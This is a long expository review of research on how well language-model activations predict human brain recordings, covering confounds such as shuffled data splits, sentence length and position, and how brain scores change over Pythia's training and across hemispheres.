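To be informative, a brain score would also need to distinguish between the existing candidate dates. An encoding model is itself a linear readout, so for agreement in Pythia-410M its score should rise when the feature becomes readable, at around 0.6 billion tokens, rather than when the model starts to use it, at around 3 billion. Four public checkpoints cover this window, at about 0.5, 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If the score rose only at the last of them, the probe's early signal might have come from the last-word shortcut, or the feature might at first have had too little variance to raise the score. The researcher would have to choose one dating rule for both curves before looking at the brain data, since the rule alone can change a date by a factor of 32.

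Many other things change in the same window. Part of speech becomes readable in Pythia-410M at about 1 billion tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B the link between a text's properties and its local geometry strengthens most between 1.1 and 17 billion tokens. An overall brain score that rises between 0.5 and 4 billion tokens would be consistent with nearly all of these dates. To support the date for agreement in particular, a researcher would need to isolate the part of the score explained by agreement but not by word identity or part of speech.

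## What the brain score of GPT-2 XL consists of

A researcher needs to know what else contributes to a brain score to isolate one feature's contribution. Researchers have broken down the brain score of GPT-2 XL more thoroughly than that of any other model. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, with about 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers of width 1,600.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings, using only voxels, electrodes or regions that respond to language. GPT-2 XL scored best overall.

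| Dataset | Recording | Task | Size | GPT-2 XL, share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | Reading short passages, one sentence at a time | 384 sentences (9 people) and 243 sentences (6 people) | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko | ECoG | Reading separate sentences, one word at a time | 52 sentences of 8 words (5 people) | close to 100% |
| Blank | fMRI | Listening to stories | 8 stories, 1,317 scans (5 people) | 32% |

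Across the models, brain scores rose with accuracy at predicting the next word (r = 0.44), but not with performance on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

They also scored the models with random weights, before any training. Untrained GPT-2 XL still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. Training improved scores by 53% on average across models, but it lowered some models' scores on the Fedorenko and Blank data. They concluded that a model's architecture contributes a good deal to its match with the brain. If so, a curve of brain scores over training would start well above zero, before the model had learned anything about language.

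### Shuffled and contiguous splits

Schrimpf and colleagues fitted each regression on 80% of the stimuli and tested it on the other 20%, which they chose without regard to passage. With this shuffled split, the fitting set could contain the first and third sentences of a passage while the test set contained the second. A contiguous split instead keeps whole passages, sentences or stories out of the fitting set.

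*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets to see how much this matters. Neighbouring brain responses resemble each other only partly because of the text, but with a shuffled split a regression can exploit all of the resemblance.

The team built a predictor that could only exploit this resemblance. It has one column per sentence in the dataset. Each sentence has its highest value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of its neighbours in the same passage, and zeros everywhere else. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.1 in that passage's columns. The predictor contains information about which sentences came close together in time, but none about their words or grammar.

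On shuffled splits of the Pereira data, this autocorrelation predictor predicted brain responses better than GPT-2 XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 62.7% in the 243-sentence one. On contiguous splits it must score zero, because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros in the fitting set, so the regression has no data from which to estimate their weights.

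The choice of split also changes which layers best predict brain responses. On shuffled splits, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers predicted the Pereira responses best and its middle layers worst, but on contiguous splits the middle layers did best. The ranking of layers nearly reversed, with a correlation between the two sets of layer scores of −0.929 in the 384-sentence experiment and −0.764 in the other.

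Subtracting a constant can't correct a shuffled score, because the inflation differs between layers and could differ between checkpoints too. If a model's activations began to vary more smoothly from one sentence to the next during training, its shuffled score could rise even if the model had learned nothing that generalises to a new passage.

The same group extended the work to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), which circulated in 2025 as a preprint titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. On contiguous splits, the link between next-word prediction and brain score depended on including static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant on any of the three datasets with the best method of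 extracting activations for each model. Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the three datasets and note that studies with longer stories and more data often find the correlation.

Shuffled splits are mostly a problem in studies of these three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one with shuffled splits. But shuffled splits also inflate scores on other datasets. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) found substantially higher scores with shuffled splits than with contiguous ones on two story-listening datasets. Removing the scans next to the boundaries of the contiguous splits lowered scores further. According to *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), Brain-Score, a public benchmark that includes the three disputed datasets, now keeps each passage, story or sentence together when it splits the data.

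### What an untrained model predicts

An untrained model can predict some of the Pereira responses even on contiguous splits. Feghhi and colleagues suspected that two simple properties of the stimuli explained this: the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage. Untrained GPT-2 XL encodes both, for reasons unrelated to language.

GPT-2's activations reflect a sentence's position because the model adds a list of numbers to each token according to its place in the input. Before training, these numbers are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position have similar activations. The activations also reflect sentence length because a function inside each layer turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues represented each sentence by the sum of its tokens' activations, so this positive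 average adds up to more in longer sentences.

Length and position together accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained model explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 100% in the 243-sentence one. These two properties alone also predicted the responses better on average than any combination that included the untrained model. After correcting for the number of tests, the team found no voxel that the untrained activations helped to predict. Brain-score curves over Pythia's training start from untrained models, which need the same comparison.

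### Adding word vectors fairly

Length and position explain much less of the trained model's score, so Feghhi and colleagues added static word vectors. They replaced pronouns with the words they stood for, then summed the vectors of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence. This sum represents roughly what a sentence is about, but not its word order or grammar.

A regression that combines these features with GPT-2 XL has one predictor for length, four for position, 1,024 for the word vectors and 1,600 for the model's activations. Ordinary ridge regression applies the same penalty λ to all of them. A penalty strong enough to stop the regression from fitting noise with 1,600 activations can also suppress the weight on sentence length. The regression would then miss some of what length can predict, and this might be wrongly attributed to GPT-2 XL.

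Banded ridge regression gives each set of predictors its own penalty. For two sets, X₁ and X₂, it minimises

‖y − X₁w₁ − X₂w₂‖² + λ₁‖w₁‖² + λ₂‖w₂‖²

The researcher chooses λ₁ and λ₂ together, by the same kind of trial as for a single λ. If X₂ only repeats what X₁ provides, the best λ₂ can be so large that X₂ has almost no effect. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a form of automatic selection and shows that it improves both prediction and interpretability.

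With noisy data the selection is imperfect, and adding useless predictors can still lower the score on held-out passages. Feghhi and colleagues therefore used, for each voxel, the subset of features that predicted it best. This raised the average score for length, position and word vectors in the 384-sentence experiment from 0.0248 to 0.0285. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because they chose the subsets by their scores on the test data.

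These scores are in R², the share of variance explained on held-out data:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error when always predicting the mean of the fitting data)

An R² of 0.0285 means that predicting responses from the features gives 2.85% less squared error than always predicting the average response. GPT-2 XL alone reached 0.0315 in the 384-sentence experiment and 0.0371 in the 243-sentence one.

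### Unique variance, worked from the published means

Let M be the simple features and L the language model. The unique variance of L is the improvement when L joins M:

unique variance of L = R²(M + L) − R²(M)

Dividing this by what L explains alone gives the part of L's score that M cannot account for. The rest is the share that M explains:

share explained by M = 1 − [R²(M + L) − R²(M)] / R²(L)

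Let M denote length, position and static word vectors together. In the 384-sentence experiment, M alone averaged 0.0285, and M with GPT-2 XL averaged 0.0362, so the unique variance of GPT-2 XL is 0.0362 − 0.0285 = 0.0077. GPT-2 XL alone scored 0.0315, so M explains 1 − 0.0077/0.0315, or 75.6%, of that score. The same calculation for the 243-sentence experiment gives 1 − 0.0050/0.0371, or 86.5%.

Feghhi and colleagues report 81.2% and 90.1%. These differ from the percentages above because they calculated each participant's share and then averaged the shares, whereas the calculation above averages the R² values first. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 0.05 of the variance in one person, of which 0.015 is unique, and 0.01 in another, of which 0.001 is unique. The shares that are not unique are 70% and 90%, which average 80%. Averaging the variances first gives 1 − 0.008/0.03, or 73%, because the person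 with more explained variance counts for more. Feghhi and colleagues also capped each participant's share at 100%.

The table gives the same calculation for every set of simple features that Feghhi and colleagues tried. Each row adds new features to those in the rows above it.

| Simple features (M) | Sentences | R² of M | R² of M with GPT-2 XL | Unique to GPT-2 XL | Share from the means | Published share |
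|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 384 | 0.0147 | 0.0340 | 0.0193 | 39% | 39.1% |
| | 243 | 0.0333 | 0.0477 | 0.0144 | 61% | 60.7% |
| + static word vectors | 384 | 0.0285 | 0.0362 | 0.0077 | 76% | 81.2% |
| | 243 | 0.0478 | 0.0528 | 0.0050 | 87% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 384 | 0.0324 | 0.0377 | 0.0053 | 83% | 86.2% |
| | 243 | 0.0508 | 0.0548 | 0.0040 | 89% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 384 | 0.0354 | 0.0388 | 0.0034 | 89% | 89.9% |
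| | 243 | 0.0576 | 0.0579 | 0.0003 | 99% | 97.8% |

The word-sense vectors distinguish, for example, a computer mouse from the animal. To represent sentence structure, the team averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. Because these averages come from the model itself, they are not a simpler alternative to it. Their small contribution suggests that grammar accounts for little of GPT-2 XL's score on these data once the regression includes word meanings.

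The main result does not depend on which word vectors are used. With GloVe, an older set of static vectors, and without replacing the pronouns, the simple features still accounted for 85.4% and 90.1% of what GPT-2 XL explained. The figures for RoBERTa-Large were similar to those for GPT-2 XL.

### Electrodes and stories

On the ECoG data, Feghhi and colleagues found that the position of each word in its eight-word sentence alone accounted for 81.6% of the variance that trained GPT-2 XL explained. The untrained model did not significantly improve the prediction over word position for any electrode.

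Not all of this is necessarily a confound. The researchers who collected the recordings found that activity in many electrodes rises from word to word, and they linked the rise to the reader building up the meaning of the sentence. Position predicts that rise well, whatever causes it. Many sentences in the dataset also have a similar structure, so certain kinds of words tend to appear in certain positions. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overlap reflects position itself, language content that varies with position, or both.

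GPT-2 XL has less of a brain score to explain on the story data. On a contiguous split, it predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant did. On a shuffled split, the autocorrelation predictor's R² was 103.6 times that of GPT-2 XL. In the later study, GPT-2 XL's score was slightly but significantly above zero in a test across participants, but position and word rate (the number of words spoken during a scan) predicted the responses better than the language models did.

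Hadidi and colleagues found that word rate, position and GloVe accounted for more than 85% of GPT-2 XL's explained variance on the Pereira data. They got similar results with RoBERTa-Large and two newer models, Llama and RWKV. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions for about 3.4% of voxels.

### One list of numbers per scan

A scan in the Pereira data covers a whole sentence, so researchers have to reduce the activations for all its tokens to one list of numbers. Schrimpf and colleagues used the last token's activations, while other studies use the mean or sum over all tokens.

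Hadidi and colleagues compared the last token, the mean and the sum on contiguous splits and found that the choice can decide which models appear most brain-like. On the Pereira data, models that read only from left to right significantly beat models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons with the last token, but fewer than 10% of comparisons favoured them with the mean or the sum. Binhuraib and colleagues got lower scores from the last token than from methods that use every token on all three of their story datasets.

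The last token of each Pereira sentence is a full stop, so a last-token score can only reflect information about the sentence that the model has gathered at that position. The model may get better at gathering it during training, and the score could therefore rise some time after the model first encodes a feature at the relevant word. Scoring the same checkpoints with the sum or mean over tokens as well would show whether the feature's apparent date of emergence depends on using the last token.

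### How far the result reaches

Small datasets limit all of these conclusions. The Pereira experiments provide only 384 or 243 sentences per participant to fit a regression on 1,600 activations, whereas Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 scans. With so few noisy measurements, a large model's activations may predict brain responses less well than they would with more data, while a predictor with five columns is hardly affected. Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

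Longer recordings provide some evidence for this. Binhuraib and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model predicted the language network's responses better than word rate or static word vectors did on story-listening data, including a dataset with more than five hours of recordings per person. But they compared total scores, so we can't tell from this result how much of the language models' advantage is unique.

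*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) did separate unique variance, using banded ridge regression on recordings in three languages. Layer 12 of multilingual BERT explained unique variance in 46 brain areas when compared with the model's own input vectors, which ignore context. The input vectors explained no unique variance in any area. Yet FastText, a separately trained set of static word vectors, predicted brain responses as well as or better than multilingual BERT overall. A model's activations can thus predict brain responses much better than its own input vectors do, but no better than good word vectors trained separately. A study of when language features emerge in training should therefore include separately trained word vectors in its baseline.

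The share becomes unstable when the language model explains almost nothing, as on the Blank data, because its denominator, R²(L), is then close to zero. All of these reanalyses cover only the language network. Hadidi and colleagues suggest that simple features such as position and word rate may do particularly well there compared with other parts of the brain.

### Following unique variance through training

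The ordinary brain score is a poor measure of when language features emerge during training. It can rise because word identity or position becomes easier to decode from the activations, even if the model has learned nothing new about grammar.

Parra's experiments show how little the Pereira score can depend on grammar. Parra trained small GPT-2 models on either simple English stories or computer code, and compared them with untrained copies. On the 243-sentence data, the average correlation was 0.064 for untrained models, 0.069 for those trained on code and 0.122 for those trained on English. English training seems to matter, but with only three untrained models, the difference between English and no training was not significant after correction. On the ECoG data, English training did not improve the correlation.

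Parra then scrambled the words within each sentence of the English stories before training. The models' scores on the 243-sentence data fell by only 0.004 on average. With three models per condition, this difference was not detectable, though a small loss could have been missed. But if a model can reach about the same score without ever seeing normal English word order, a rise in that score cannot show when the model learned word order.

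Parra recommends reading brain scores as increments over a matched untrained model. This removes the contribution of the architecture, but it leaves in any word information that the model picks up during training. The better quantity to follow is unique variance above a baseline of simple features. At checkpoint c,

unique variance at c = R²(baseline + activations at c) − R²(baseline)

The baseline has the same score at every checkpoint because it does not depend on the model. In the following invented example, it explains 0.028 of the variance.

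| Tokens (billions) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the activations alone | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| R² of baseline and activations together | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Unique variance | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The ordinary score, which uses the activations alone, passes half of its total gain by 1 billion tokens, while unique variance does not until 16 billion. Most of the early rise in the ordinary score comes from the model learning information that the baseline already contained.

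Unique variance is a cautious measure because it excludes any variance the model shares with the baseline. On the ECoG data, a baseline that includes word position would also remove any meaning-related activity that rises steadily through the sentence. Unique variance might then not increase when the model learns a feature that strongly correlates with position. Also reporting the shared variance would at least show how much of the model's contribution the baseline could be removing.

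A rise in unique variance still doesn't identify the feature behind it. For subject–verb agreement, the baseline would also need to include part of speech and the last word before the verb. Each added set of features makes the analysis harder, because a full division of the variance among m sets has 2^m − 1 parts, or 31 for five sets. The effect also has to be large enough to measure. Once length, position and word vectors were in the regression, everything else in fully trained GPT-2 XL added only 0.0077 and 0.0050 to R² in the two Pereira experiments, and agreement could account for only part of that.

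## Pythia's training compared with the brain's language network

Researchers have tracked brain scores during the training of GPT-2 and Pythia, but both times they reported the ordinary score, not the unique variance explained beyond a baseline of simple features. The Pythia study still attributes the rise in scores to grammar.

### An earlier result from GPT-2

In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model needs far more text than a child hears to predict brain responses. They trained four copies of a 12-layer GPT-2, one each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. On the Pereira data, the model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of ten, scored about as well as a fully trained GPT-2. The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words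 scored significantly lower.

The model read the 100 million words repeatedly and had processed 1.87 billion tokens by the time it was tested, so the 100 million figure doesn't show when the features emerged. A second experiment is easier to compare with Pythia because it tested a GPT-2 during training, at about 10 million, 105 million, 1.05 billion, 10.5 billion and 105 billion tokens, using a 9-billion-token corpus. The score was significantly below its final level at the first two checkpoints but not at the third. Early layers came close to their best score by 105 million tokens and later layers by about 1 billion, so the timing also depends on the layer.

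These scores come from a lenient test, because Hosseini and colleagues followed the shuffled-split procedure of Schrimpf and colleagues. They also used ordinary least squares, which has no penalty to limit overfitting, with 768 activations as predictors and only about 307 or 194 sentences for fitting.

### Eight models and 128 units

AlKhamissi and colleagues used many more checkpoints and a stricter split. They scored eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in training. They added two fMRI datasets, Tuckute and Narratives, to the Pereira, Fedorenko and Blank recordings. In Tuckute, five people read 1,000 separate six-word sentences, and the dataset gives one number per sentence, the average response of the whole language network. In Narratives, five people listened to the same two stories.

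The team held out whole topics or stories where it could. Narratives has too few stories for that, so the team cut its stories into segments and held out segments instead.

The encoding model used 128 units, or single activations, rather than a whole layer. The team chose the units that responded most selectively to sentences, using a version of the brain localizer. Every model therefore had the same number of predictors, so wide models had no built-in advantage. With 128 units, the average score fell slightly from the 1-billion-parameter model to the largest one. The ranking of the models hardly changed with 1,024 or 4,096 units.

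Selecting only 128 units limits how well the brain score can show when a feature emerges. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of width 4,096, or about 131,000 activations per token, so the selected units are about a thousandth of the total. A probe can detect grammatical agreement along any direction in a layer, but this brain score can reflect it only if it affects the selected units.

The average score stayed at the untrained level until about 128 million tokens (step 64), rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion (step 4,000) and then stayed roughly level up to 300 billion. Individual models peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and some declined afterwards. The curve had a very similar shape at all model sizes.

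Training tokens therefore increase about 60-fold over the course of the rise. All the dates for the emergence of agreement and part of speech in Pythia-410M, from 0.6 to 3 billion tokens, fall within it, so we can't use the curve to choose between them.

As a control, AlKhamissi and colleagues also used three of the models to predict responses in the primary visual cortex of the Pereira participants. Those scores hardly changed during training, while scores for the language network rose at around 4 billion tokens. The participants were reading, so their visual cortex had features to respond to, such as the amount of print on the screen. It therefore seems unlikely that the activations simply became better predictors of brain signals in general. But the primary visual cortex does little processing of grammar or word meaning, so this control can't separate the two as explanations for the rise.

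### Formal and functional competence

To find out which abilities the brain score tracks, the team tested the same checkpoints on benchmarks of formal and functional competence. They measured formal competence as the average score on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and SyntaxGym, which has 31 grammatical tests. They measured functional competence as the average score on six benchmarks of world knowledge and social, physical and commonsense reasoning. This comparison leaves out the three smallest models because they stayed at chance on many of the functional tests.

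Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion training tokens, close to where the brain score did, while functional competence kept growing. The timing for formal competence depends on the model and the measure. In OLMo-2, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier saw the acceptability of generated text change between 5 and 13 billion tokens.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then predicted the brain score from each kind of competence, using a regression with a single weight and ten-fold cross-validation. Formal competence had the higher R². A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the paired R² values gave W = 0 and p < 0.002. W = 0 means that formal competence had the higher R² in every fold, and with ten pairs the lowest possible p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.00195. The test assumes that the folds are independent, but they come from the same few training runs, in which neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other much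 as neighbouring sentences do in a shuffled split.

A bigger difficulty is that any two curves that rise and then flatten at about the same time will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The numbers below are invented.

| Tokens (billions) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Early skill (%) | 50 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
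| Late skill (%) | 25 | 25 | 28 | 34 | 42 | 50 |

The squared correlation with the brain score is 0.98 for the early skill and 0.63 for the late one. The early skill could equally be grammar or the spelling of common words.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that formal competence "actively drives" the brain score early in training. Their comparison supports the weaker claim that the score depends mostly on what the model has finished learning by about 8 billion tokens. This is evidence against world knowledge and reasoning contributing much to the score in the language network. It is unknown whether those abilities improve predictions for other brain regions. The team would expect them to do so in the multiple demand network, a set of areas involved in reasoning, but the language tasks used in existing recordings do not engage that network reliably enough to test this.

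### Why the brain score rises first

The brain score starts to rise before the formal benchmark scores do, which seems to count against the claim that grammar drives the rise. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark scores may lag because each item is scored pass or fail. Suppose a model gives a grammatical sentence a tenth of the probability of its ungrammatical partner, and later nine tenths. The model has learned a lot, but it still fails the pair because the ungrammatical sentence remains more probable.

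Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia's probability advantage for correct word forms starts to grow by about 100 million training tokens, close to where the brain score begins to rise. But the abrupt grammatical transition that Chen and colleagues saw in masked models remained when they switched to continuous measures.

The order could also arise because an encoding model uses activations, and a probe could decode agreement from Pythia-410M's activations well before the model used it. But the probe could do this only from 0.6 billion tokens, well after 128 million, so something else must explain the first part of the rise.

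Word-level information is the obvious candidate. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared models' word probabilities with a few simple statistics at more than 1,400 checkpoints, including Pythia's. The probabilities first followed the frequency of individual words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Within the first 10 to 100 steps (about 20 to 210 million tokens in Pythia), they also began to correlate with how similar a word's meaning is to its context. Word frequency, similarity to context and the frequency of sequences up to five words long together explained up to 98% of the variance in these probabilities.

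The same timing appears inside the network. Wang and colleagues measured how well word frequency could be read from five layers of Pythia-1B and found the steepest rise between 67 and 134 million tokens, just before the brain score rises above its untrained level. Studies of fully trained models also suggest that brain scores depend more on words than on syntax. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, altered the sentences they gave to a model and found that losing word meaning hurt brain prediction more than losing syntax. Parra's models scored almost as well on the 243-sentence Pereira data when trained on text with scrambled word order as when trained on normal text.

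The timing of the start of the rise therefore fits the word-level explanation better than the grammatical one. Between about 0.5 and 8 billion tokens, both could contribute. Adding separately trained word vectors to the regression at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise grammar could still explain.

### What untrained models contribute

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models reach about half the score of trained ones on the Pereira data, even with whole topics held out. Moving from sentence-level to topic-level splits halved the trained score and cut the untrained score by more. To find out why untrained models score this well, they built untrained two-block networks with various architectures and predicted brain responses from the last token's activations. Networks that combined information from several tokens, even by simply averaging them, did better than networks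 that used only the last one. Within a single transformer block, attention with position encoding worked best. The team concluded that untrained models predict brain responses because they integrate context.

Sentence length and position would produce much the same pattern, and they accounted for nearly all of what untrained GPT-2 XL predicted. Attention and position encoding both help make length and position readable at the last token. A network that sees only the last token is also a poor comparison on the Pereira data, because every sentence there ends in a full stop. Its activations would be nearly identical for all sentences and could predict almost nothing.

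The team's comparison of two kinds of position encoding also fits this explanation. GPT-2's encoding labels each token with its absolute position, while rotary encoding, which Pythia uses, affects only how tokens attend to one another. Both allow a network to integrate context, but GPT-2's encoding gave the higher score. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that it may help by tracking word positions.

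However, their untrained models scored higher when given the real text than their trained models did when given random tokens in sequences of the same length. If only length mattered, the random sequences should have scored as well, unless the random tokens added so much noise that the regression could no longer use length. Pythia's untrained score may therefore reflect more than length and position, though testing this directly would require including both in the regression.

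The architecture alone is not enough to predict brain responses. Hosseini and colleagues scored two untrained versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. The version with the standard settings predicted responses well above chance. For the other, they drew all the weights, including those of the normalisation steps, from a narrow distribution around zero, and it scored about zero. They argue that a trained model's score means little unless it exceeds the score an untrained model can reach.

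Untrained models score slightly above chance on formal benchmarks and at chance on functional ones, which AlKhamissi and colleagues take as further support for a link with grammar. But an untrained model gives nearly the same probability to every token, so it tends to give a higher probability to the sentence with fewer tokens. If the correct sentence is the shorter one slightly more often than not, the model could score above chance without any knowledge of grammar.

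### Baselines and the weight of each dataset

The study's controls are random tokens, untrained models and the visual cortex. None of its regressions includes sentence length, position, word rate or static word vectors. How much this omission matters depends on which recordings contribute most to the average.

The appendices give SmolLM2-360M's scores on each dataset. This model is from another family and has public checkpoints every 250 billion tokens up to 4 trillion. The last column below is calculated from the mean over its 16 checkpoints.

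| Dataset | Noise ceiling (correlation) | Normalised score, lowest to highest | Share of the five-dataset total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 0.086 (384 sentences), 0.144 (243 sentences) | 0.96–1.14 | 42% |
| Fedorenko | 0.222 | 0.55–0.87 | 31% |
| Tuckute | 0.559 | 0.47–0.63 | 21% |
| Blank | 0.178 | 0.06–0.26 | 5% |
| Narratives | 0.181 | 0.01–0.05 | 1% |

The two story datasets contribute about 6% of the total. On Blank, a typical normalised score of 0.13 corresponds to a raw correlation of only about 0.02. The average therefore mostly reflects scores on separate sentences and short passages. Nearly three quarters of it comes from Pereira and Fedorenko, where simple features accounted for most of what GPT-2 XL explained. Pythia's shares may differ somewhat, but its scores are normalised by the same ceilings.

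Those ceilings also affect the shape of the averaged curve. In Parra's small GPT-2 models, English training raised the raw correlation by 0.057 on the 243-sentence Pereira data and by 0.051 on Tuckute. Dividing by the ceilings in the table changes these gains to 0.40 and 0.09. Nearly equal raw gains would therefore move the average by very different amounts, and the timing of its rise will mostly reflect Pereira. A Pereira score above 1 also suggests that its ceiling is too low, which further inflates Pereira's weight in the average.

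SmolLM2's first checkpoint comes after 250 billion tokens, too late to confirm the early trajectory. During the plateau, its average brain score fluctuated between 0.47 and 0.54 with no clear trend.

### Next-word prediction and reading times

Pythia's brain score rises as its error in predicting the next word falls, but this correlation weakens after about 2 billion tokens of training. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the same pattern between brain score and fit to reading times, which they measured by comparing reading times with the model's surprisal for each word (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word). In the larger models, this second correlation turned negative late in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret this as models outgrowing human language processing once they predict words better than people do.

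Some weakening of the correlation is expected because most checkpoints after 2 billion tokens lie on the plateau, where the brain score changes little except through noise. Hosseini and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain level, better next-word prediction no longer brings higher brain scores.

The change in reading times is real, however, and does not depend on brain data. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested the Pythia checkpoints on reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and ten people who read newspaper editorials. They measured how much surprisal improved a regression that already included word length and position:

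gain = log-likelihood(baseline + surprisal) − log-likelihood(baseline)

For most model sizes, surprisal improved the fit to reading times most at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and the improvement then shrank. By the end of training, larger models fitted reading times worse than smaller ones. Oh and Schuler note that adding word frequency to the baseline might move the peak. AlKhamissi and colleagues correlated surprisal directly with reading time and summed surprisal over each word's tokens, so word length could account for some of their correlation.

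Surprisal, a single number per word, can get worse at predicting human data even when the activations do not. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that surprisal from larger models is also worse at predicting brain recordings. Pythia's activation-based score, by contrast, mostly stays level after its peak.

The two-billion-token mark may depend on the training setup. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changes how many updates a model receives per token. The models best fit reading times at very different token counts, around 64 million for some of them. On three of four reading datasets, the best fit coincided with the rapid appearance of specialised attention heads, including heads that link grammatically related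 words.

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. These models did worse on BLiMP than ordinary ones, but late in training they fitted reading times better. Aoyama and Wilcox left scoring the models on brain recordings to future work. If such a model's brain score rose on the usual schedule despite its poor grammar, that would be much stronger evidence against AlKhamissi and colleagues' explanation than any comparison of curves from ordinary training.

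## Grammar and the left-right difference in OLMo-2

In the Pythia study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, the total brain score started to rise before the grammar scores did, probably because so much besides grammar contributes to it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tried a narrower measure, the difference between the two halves of the brain:

asymmetry = mean r in the left hemisphere − mean r in the right hemisphere

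The left hemisphere is dominant for language in roughly 90% of healthy people, and language disorders most often follow damage to that side. If a model learns something that is processed mainly in the left hemisphere, the left-right difference in how well it predicts brain responses should grow.

### Larger models show more asymmetry

Early encoding studies found almost no difference between the left and right hemispheres. In 2016, Alexander Huth and colleagues predicted brain responses to stories from word vectors and got nearly the same map in both hemispheres. They noted that this was hard to reconcile with the evidence from brain damage.

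Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, found that the symmetry between hemispheres disappears with better models. They tested 28 trained models from eight families, with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters. The average correlation rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.95), and so did the left-right difference (r = 0.89). The smallest GPT-2 predicted both hemispheres about equally well, while Qwen1.5-14B predicted the left hemisphere better.

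The effect is small. In the charts Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier presented with the 2024 study, average correlations range from about 0.40 to 0.46, and the difference between hemispheres ranges from around zero to about 0.02.

The left-right asymmetry also depends on training, since it did not grow with model size in untrained models. Before training, Pythia-6.9B predicted responses in the right hemisphere slightly better than in the left, but this reversed during training.

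Other groups have found parts of this pattern. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports the effect of size on the total score in ECoG recordings. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, fitted six multilingual models to each participant separately. Scores were generally higher on the left, but the total score didn't rise consistently between about 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) used recordings from electrodes inside the brain and found that models' representations of phrases and sentences resembled left-hemisphere activity more than right-hemisphere activity. All three studies used fully trained models, so they can't show when the asymmetry emerges during training.

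### What subtraction removes

Anything that raises the score equally in both hemispheres cancels out of the left-right difference. Suppose that over training, better word information adds 0.10 to the score in each hemisphere, while grammar adds 0.03 on the left and 0.01 on the right. Grammar then accounts for a sixth of the 0.12 rise in the average score, but all of the 0.02 rise in the left-right difference. These numbers are invented, and real correlations don't add up this neatly.

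Some of the simple features that Feghhi and colleagues found contributed to GPT-2 XL's score, such as sentence length and position, might cancel in this way. Word meaning might too, judging by the symmetrical maps from word vectors. But these influences may not be equal on the two sides, so several could remain after the subtraction.

Signal quality is the most obvious one. If the left-hemisphere recordings were cleaner, so that every contribution there was 10% larger, word information in the example would add 0.11 on the left and 0.10 on the right. The asymmetry would then include 0.01 unrelated to grammar. In the real data, a 5% advantage for the left on a score of 0.43 would produce a difference of about 0.02.

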